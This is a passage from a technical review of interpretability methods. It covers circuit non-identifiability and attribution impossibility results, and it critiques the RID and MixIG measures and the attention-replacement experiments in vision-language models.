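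Other component scores fit less easily. Direct logit attribution holds everything after a component fixed, so it approximates an altered network. RelP and AttnLRP change the slopes by design, and attention weights do not involve the output at all. Changing one component can also change later ones, whereas covering part of an image leaves the other pixels unchanged. Component methods therefore have to specify whether later components may respond, a choice that does not arise for input features.

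One alternative view is that the three fields should keep developing separately because they have different purposes. Work on input features aims to explain decisions, work on training data often aims to select good examples, and work on components aims to reverse-engineer algorithms. Each field can then compare its methods with the relevant alternatives, such as pruning for component methods and other ways of choosing a small training set for training-data methods. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within each field but argue that this is not a strong reason against unification. Their argument seems right for algorithms but less convincing for the meaning of a score, because the purpose determines which neighbourhood is appropriate.

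### When several explanations fit equally well

All of these theories can define a score exactly without determining a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit keeps some components and sets the others to 0. Intervening on a component outside the circuit does not change the circuit's output.

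| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs, so such data can't identify the circuit. Preferring small circuits leaves A and B tied, and because they play the same role in the model, no rule that treats them equally can choose between them. Forcing each component to 1 selects the larger circuit. In a big network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

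The number of candidates can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced it perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They also proposed two algorithms and searched for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

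Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals overstate the variety somewhat, since adding a redundant neuron to a valid circuit makes another valid circuit. The networks are also tiny and perform only logic or simple digit recognition. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scale needs to show why. The backup name movers in GPT-2-small show that one kind of redundancy does occur in a language model.

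*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two claims that papers often conflate. The first is about the size of a component's mediated effect, which has a single correct value once the researcher has fixed the inputs and the intervention. The second, that the mechanism is located in that component, is not identifiable because other components might also be sufficient.

The paper proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure errors. Interchange accuracy and circuit faithfulness are both special cases. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. The proposal comes closest to a common framework for the field's methods, but it leaves all three choices open. Two studies with different questions would still produce scores that can't be compared, although readers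 could see why.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on how it will be used. Either A or B is enough for a small model that reproduces the output, but removing only A will not disable the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept a similar situation, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

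### An impossibility result for input features

Some methods for scoring input features, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, are both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores sum to the change in the output, and linear means much the same as Shapley's additivity. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that for broad classes of models, including neural networks, using these scores to predict how the output responds when a feature changes may be no better than random guessing.

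A simple case shows why. Suppose the reference value of a feature x is 0 and its actual value is 1, and consider two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models go from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 while g falls to 0.88. We cannot tell from the score whether a small increase in x will raise or lower the output.

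The arithmetic stays the same if x is a head's output and the two functions are different versions of the network after it. Shapley values and integrated gradients for components therefore have the same weakness. Deletion scores also have it in this case, because deleting x lowers the output by 1 in both versions. The full theorem would need a new proof for components, because it concerns features that can vary freely, while a component's output depends on the components before it.

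The result has fairly mild practical consequences for components, because a researcher who wants to know what happens when a head's output rises by a tenth can make that change and run the model. The result mainly rules out using a score in place of that experiment.

### Which assumptions papers state

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions needed to support a causal claim about a mechanism with activation patching. The chosen components must account for every causal route to the behaviour, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel route, and the output measure must reflect the behaviour of interest. They argue that instead of stating these assumptions, papers report a validation result, such as high faithfulness, as if it established the causal claim.

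To support this, they audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed the assumptions partially. The other four did not state them. None included a test that could have falsified a core assumption, although three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation result as causal support without separating the two, and three did so partially. The two that kept them apart were mainly about how such methods fail.

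Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They added a second audit, in which two coders again found no dedicated section on assumptions in 30 papers. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and a section on assumptions would normally appear in the main text. The second audit is therefore very weak evidence that papers lack such sections.

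The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Under the stricter rule, only two of the seven activation patching papers did so, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier work on the failures of patching.

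They want papers that make causal claims to name their identification strategy, number their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge the objection that such sections could become boilerplate. How much a paper would need to state depends on its claim. A paper that reports only that patching a head on stated prompts changes the logit difference by 1.5 would need to add little, because the two runs establish that result. If the paper also claims that the model's ability resides in that head, it needs the first two patching assumptions.

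## An information-geometric account of attention and feed-forward blocks

In response to the missing theory, Xi and colleagues measure how a block changes the residual stream rather than how it affects the output. They compare the table X of residual stream vectors before the block, with one row per token, to the table X′ after it. This comparison doesn't require choosing an answer token, corrupted input or replacement value. They use two measures, one meant to capture information that is new to the stream and the other meant to capture the redistribution of information among tokens.

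### New directions in the stream

A table of S tokens by H entries can be written as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one direction in the H-dimensional space, present in every token to some degree, and its singular value σ gives its strength. Effective rank counts these patterns but gives weak ones less weight:

p_i = σ_i ÷ (sum of all σ)

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i )

Two equally strong patterns have an effective rank of 2, and strengths of 1.5 and 0.5 have one of 1.75. The first part of the measure is the change in this number:

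spectrum change = | effective rank of X′ − effective rank of X | ÷ min(S, H)

The second part, support innovation, is the share of X′ that lies outside the space X already occupied:

support innovation = [ ‖(I − P_C) X′‖ + ‖X′ (I − P_R)‖ ] ÷ ( 2 × ‖X′‖ )

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. P_R projects each token's vector onto the space spanned by the old token vectors, so the second term measures what cannot be written as a combination of the old vectors. P_C does the same for the columns of the table, which record how each entry varies from token to token. The Representation Information Discrepancy (RID) is the sum of spectrum change and support innovation. It ranges from 0 to 2, and Xi and colleagues call what it measures "innovation".

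### Mixing between tokens

The other measure starts from the cosine similarity between token vectors, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For each token t, the method turns its similarities to all tokens j into shares that sum to one:

P_tj = (cos_tj + 1) ÷ Σ_k (cos_tk + 1)

Token mixing entropy is the average over tokens of −Σ_j P_tj log P_tj. It is high when every token resembles all the others about equally. Mixing Information Gain (MixIG) is this entropy after a block minus its value before the block. Xi and colleagues use it to measure what they call reconfiguration.

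If two tokens are the rows of X = [[1,0,0],[0,1,0]], both singular values are 1, so the effective rank is 2. The cosine between the tokens is 0, so each token's shares are ⅔ and ⅓ and the token mixing entropy is 0.637.

Suppose a block adds a third direction to the first token, which gives [[1,0,1],[0,1,0]]. The new entry has length 1 and the whole table has length √3, so support innovation is 1 ÷ (2 × 1.732) = 0.289. The effective rank falls slightly, to 1.97, which adds 0.015, so RID is about 0.30. The two tokens are still perpendicular, so MixIG is 0.

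Suppose instead that we add half of each token's vector to the other's, which gives [[1,0.5,0],[0.5,1,0]]. Support innovation is 0 because no new direction appears. The effective rank falls to 1.75, so RID is 0.12. The cosine rises to 0.8 and the shares become 0.526 and 0.474, which gives a MixIG of 0.055.

### Results for 15 models

Xi and colleagues applied both measures to every layer of 15 openly released vision-language models from the Qwen-2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT families. According to the main text, they sampled 1,000 cases from each benchmark, but according to an appendix, this part of the study used only POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

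| Update | RID | MixIG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Feed-forward block | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Noise in place of the attention update | 0.61 | −0.80 |
| Attention with random query, key and value matrices | 0.44 | −0.50 |

They conclude that attention preserves the existing space and rearranges what is in it, while feed-forward blocks expand it. This fits the older view of feed-forward blocks as memories that add something not in the context. The two noise controls have a much higher RID than real attention, so attention's low value seems to be learned.

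The values in the MixIG column can't be on the scale of the printed formula. Each layer starts from the stream that the previous one left, so the gains of all blocks must sum to the final entropy minus the initial entropy. With averages of 0.61 and 0.02, the total over 28 layers would be 17.6. But the entropy can't exceed log S, which is 6.4 for 600 tokens, or 9.2 in bits. The possible change is far smaller still, because perpendicular tokens already receive half the weight of identical ones. If 600 perpendicular vectors all became identical, the entropy would rise by less than 0.001. Xi and colleagues must have rescaled or aggregated the values in a way that the paper does not explain. The contrast between attention and feed-forward blocks may still hold, but the sizes of the values have no clear meaning.

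RID has a clearer scale, but it is unclear what counts as small. Xi and colleagues treat attention's RID of 0.06 as negligible because switching off rotary position encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens, gives a RID of 0.062. But removing this information may change the model's output substantially, so a RID of this size may not be negligible.

### Size, rank and direction

A block can have a low RID because its update points in familiar directions or because the update is short. In the first example, adding 0.2 instead of 1 in the new direction lowers RID from 0.30 to 0.07, a larger relative gap than the one between feed-forward blocks and attention. The noise control is some evidence against the second explanation for attention, since noise with the same mean and variance as the attention update still gives 0.61. But the noise is spread evenly over tokens and directions,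 whereas a real update may be concentrated in a few attention sinks with very large entries. There is no such control for feed-forward blocks. Rescaling the attention and feed-forward updates to the same length before computing RID would be a more direct test.

Long vectors also dominate the measure, because support innovation uses squared entries. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe disparity in vector length in multimodal models of the common design, so RID may describe some kinds of token much more than others.

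RID also depends on the number of tokens. If the S rows of X are independent and S is smaller than H, the old columns already span every possible pattern over tokens, so the first support term is always 0. If S is larger than H and X has full rank, the second term is 0 instead. If we add a third token, (0,0,1), to the first example, the three tokens span the whole space, so the same update to the first token has no support innovation. RID falls from 0.30 to 0.07, and what remains comes entirely from the change in effective rank.

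LLaVA-1.5-7B uses 576 tokens per image and has a residual stream 4,096 entries wide, so a typical prompt leaves many directions free. A prompt with several images could leave none. This makes RID hard to compare between models or between prompts of different lengths, but it doesn't by itself favour attention over feed-forward blocks, because both process the same tokens.

A cut-off that treats very weak patterns as absent would lower the rank and restore the lost term. Xi and colleagues define rank as the number of singular values above zero and state no cut-off in the main text or appendices. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) warns that rank in this strict sense is highly sensitive to numerical noise. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), every singular value of the residual stream exceeded 1% of the largest, so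 even a 1% cut-off would have left the stream at full rank.

The same study gives some independent support for a difference between the two kinds of block. Keeping 39.1% of the dimensions of the attention outputs recovered over 99% of the loss caused by zeroing them, while feed-forward outputs needed 95.3%. Attention therefore writes in fewer directions, but those directions could still be new to the stream, so the result does not show that attention preserves the existing space.

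Other evidence goes against the word "expanding". Spectrum change is an absolute value, so a block that narrows the stream scores as high as one that widens it by the same amount. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) keeps the sign. At one bottleneck in the text models Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average and feed-forward blocks lowered it by 6.6%. The signs were the same for both models on all three datasets. These results show that a feed-forward block can have a positive RID while compressing the stream, but they don't contradict the averages over all layers of vision-language models.

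Even effective rank can't be compared between papers unless they average over examples in the same way. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) measures it before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward block, but averages the singular values over examples before computing the effective rank. For two examples with singular values (1, 1) and (1, 0), this gives 1.89, while computing each example's effective rank and then averaging gives 1.5.

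### Changes in the stream and changes in the output

Two more updates to the same two-token table show that the measures are only loosely related to a model's answer. The first row below repeats the earlier mixing example for comparison.

| Update to [[1,0,0],[0,1,0]] | Result | RID | MixIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token receives half of the other | [[1,0.5,0],[0.5,1,0]] | 0.12 | 0.055 |
| Both tokens receive the same new vector | [[1,0,1],[0,1,1]] | 0.39 | 0.046 |
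| The tokens exchange vectors | [[0,1,0],[1,0,0]] | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the tokens become more alike although no information moves between them. A feed-forward block could do this by adding the same constant to every token. MixIG therefore measures similarity, which can result from communication between tokens but also from other causes.

In the third row, both measures are 0. Xi and colleagues prove in an appendix that a RID of 0 means that X and X′ occupy the same space, and conclude that X′ contains no new information. But if the model reads its answer from the last token, and the first two entries are the logits for "John" and "Mary", the exchange changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". The measures can also be above 0 when the answer stays the same, for example when a block writes a large new vector at a position that no later component reads.

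RID and MixIG therefore can't show which attribution method is right when, for example, ablation and attribution patching rank different heads first. Both rankings concern a chosen output, and neither RID nor MixIG includes one.

Xi and colleagues largely accept this in the appendix comparing their framework with earlier work. They write that attribution, tracing and circuit studies locate a behaviour or stored pattern, while their own measures, innovation and reconfiguration, describe how a block transforms the shared stream. They call the two approaches complementary and say that their measures are not direct substitutes for attribution. They claim a diagnostic advantage, because a low value identifies a particular block or layer as a target for intervention. This claim is more modest than the paper's opening complaint about attribution suggests. The framework offers a common scale for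 describing updates but does not change the estimands of component scores.

Information decomposition, a different branch of information theory, stays closer to the model's output. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) argues that attention maps show where information goes but not what predictive content it has, and that gradients measure sensitivity to the input. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu et al., 2026) separates tasks that depend on fusing image and text from tasks that depend mainly on knowledge, and finds that some model families rely on fusion and others on language. Such a decomposition could show whether a task needs the image at all, which matters for the experiment that follows.

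### Replacing attention scores

Xi and colleagues did intervene on the output in a second experiment. They replaced the attention scores in selected layers and heads with one of three fixed patterns, which they computed once per input and shared across those heads:

- the attention map from the last layer of the vision encoder
- the visual complexity of each image patch, computed from its edges and its variation in brightness
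- Gaussian noise

Each head still used its own value and output matrices, and positions still couldn't attend to later ones. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after replacement with noise.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-VL-3B | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers affected | 1–27 | 1–27 | 18–23 | 21–27 |
| POPE (objects) | 86.1 → 87.4 | 86.5 → 87.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 86.2 → 87.3 |
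| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 59.4 → 60.5 | 65.8 → 66.5 | 47.7 → 47.6 | 56.7 → 59.1 |
| 3DSRBench (spatial relations) | 53.5 → 53.9 | 55.6 → 56.6 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 55.5 → 56.7 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 47.8 → 48.3 | 51.8 → 51.8 | 34.1 → 35.2 | 41.5 → 41.0 |
| VMC-Bench (20 datasets combined) | 72.3 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 74.8 | 48.7 → 50.7 | 66.8 → 67.8 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 67.0 → 69.1 | 69.2 → 70.4 | 41.6 → 42.7 | 46.9 → 47.0 |
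| MathVista (mathematics) | 61.5 → 61.6 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 21.9 → 22.9 | 63.7 → 64.3 |

Accuracy rose in 24 of the 28 comparisons, and the largest fall was 0.5 points. Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the visual attention in current models is redundant.

Most of the gains are small. The largest in the table, 2.4 points on RealWorldQA, amounts to about 18 of the benchmark's 765 questions, and the paper gives no error bars. Xi and colleagues also chose the layers and heads by trying several ranges on VMC-Bench, which includes questions from RealWorldQA, MMMU and MathVista. The other three benchmarks are a fairer test, and noise raised accuracy on them in all 12 cases. Noise therefore appears to do no harm in these settings, though it may not improve accuracy.

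Xi and colleagues replaced only some of the attention heads with noise. They did this in selected layers, which their summary for general readers specifies. Within each of these layers, they ranked heads by how much attention the last position gave to tokens outside the image, then replaced only a middle band. Matching the accuracies in their tables shows that the band was 30% of a layer's heads in Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and 60% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Over the whole model, they replaced about 29% of the heads in Qwen, 11% in LLaVA-1.5 and 7.5% in OneVision.

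Wider replacement did much more damage. The next table gives average accuracy on VMC-Bench with noise in the same layers.

| Heads replaced | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 48.7 | 66.8 |
| The 30% that attend most to text | 70.4 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| The default middle band | 74.8 | 50.7 | 67.8 |
| All | 71.0 | 47.1 | 30.1 |

The description of the method does not specify which token positions the replacement covered, so another researcher could not be sure of repeating the same intervention. Qwen's figure of 71.0 is hard to explain if noise replaced every score in 27 of the model's 28 layers, because the last position could then hardly have picked out the words of the question. The noise may have covered only scores that involve image tokens, which would also make sense for the other two patterns, since they have values only for image patches.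 But that would not easily explain why OneVision collapsed when the replacement affected only its last seven layers.

Fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-VL were often more fragile. With all heads in layers 1–27 replaced, Orsta-7B scored 8.7% on VMC-Bench and Ocean-R1-7B 8.6%, compared with 60.4% and 63.9% for their best bands. Xi and colleagues prompt both models to write out their reasoning before answering, so small disturbances may accumulate over a long output. That comparison doesn't include unmodified versions of either model, so we can't tell whether replacing heads even in the best bands lowered the scores.

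### Why accuracy may not fall

*Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), which uses similar replacements to test a different mechanism, recommends interpreting unchanged accuracy as a sign that the mechanism is not an information bottleneck. That interpretation is reasonable here too, but there are several ways a component could carry information without being a bottleneck.

If the 3B Qwen model used the same band as the 7B, 70% of the heads in the affected layers kept their own scores in both models. These remaining heads could compensate through self-repair and hide the loss. Replacing one band at a time also can't reveal two bands that compensate for each other.

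The noise may also leave a useful signal. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 before the softmax, the largest weight among 600 positions is usually no more than about 3%. The head then writes roughly an average of the values from all earlier positions, which may be enough to identify the kind of scene in the picture. The choice of pattern still had some effect, since patch complexity gave better results than noise in 21 of the 28 comparisons.

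In the LLaVA models, the replacement may come too late in the network. On VMC-Bench, noise in layers 2–7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B cut accuracy from 48.7% to 36.3%. Noise in layers 12–17 cut it to 46.9%, and noise in layers 18–23 caused no loss. Basu and colleagues found that attention in layers 16 and 17 of LLaVA carries information to the end of the question. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also finds that visual influence is concentrated in intermediate layers and very weak in the last ones, and confirms this by removing the image tokens.

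*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) shows how the information may move. It replaced the stream at either the image or the text positions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with values from a run on a different picture, then measured how strongly the answer followed that picture. In one setting, replacing image positions scored 0.960 at the first block, while replacing text positions had no benefit. By block 24 the scores were 0.374 and 0.364 respectively, which is consistent with visual evidence having reached the text positions. Finding that a late layer no longer needs the image positions is therefore little evidence about whether earlier layers needed them.

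These layer results also test MixIG. Xi and colleagues report strong reconfiguration in layer 0 and at about 40% of the model's depth, which is around layer 13 in a 32-layer model, and little in most other layers. In LLaVA-1.5, noise did far more damage in layers 2–7 than in layers 12–17. If LLaVA-1.5 follows the reported profile, MixIG is low in the first range and peaks in the second, so it would be a poor guide to where attention is needed.

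Finally, the tasks may not require much selection within the picture. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that such models are only weakly sensitive to token position, and attributes this to the large vectors of image tokens. A model that barely uses position will lose little when its attention among image tokens becomes random. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that the task also mattered in Transformers trained with fixed random attention. More random patterns helped with addition and matching brackets, but made no difference to judging the sentiment of reviews.

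### Misplaced attention

Xi and colleagues also claim that visual attention often misses the relevant part of the picture. They linked two image patches whenever the attention from one to the other, averaged over heads, was at least 0.1, and measured the share of links that touched the object named in a POPE question. The share was 13.1% in 100 correctly answered cases and 4.2% in 100 wrongly answered ones.

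Object size could produce the same gap, since a small object covers fewer patches and is harder to recognise. Some POPE questions are also about objects absent from the picture, which have no region to attend to, so the share depends on how many such questions each group contains. Comparing objects of equal size and using only questions about objects that are present would remove both problems.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found that a model's middle and late layers give equally strong visual attention to objects the model correctly reports and objects it invents. They measured attention to the objects a model mentions, while Xi and colleagues measured links between patches, so both findings can be true. But the result makes it less likely that a lack of attention explains most errors of this kind.
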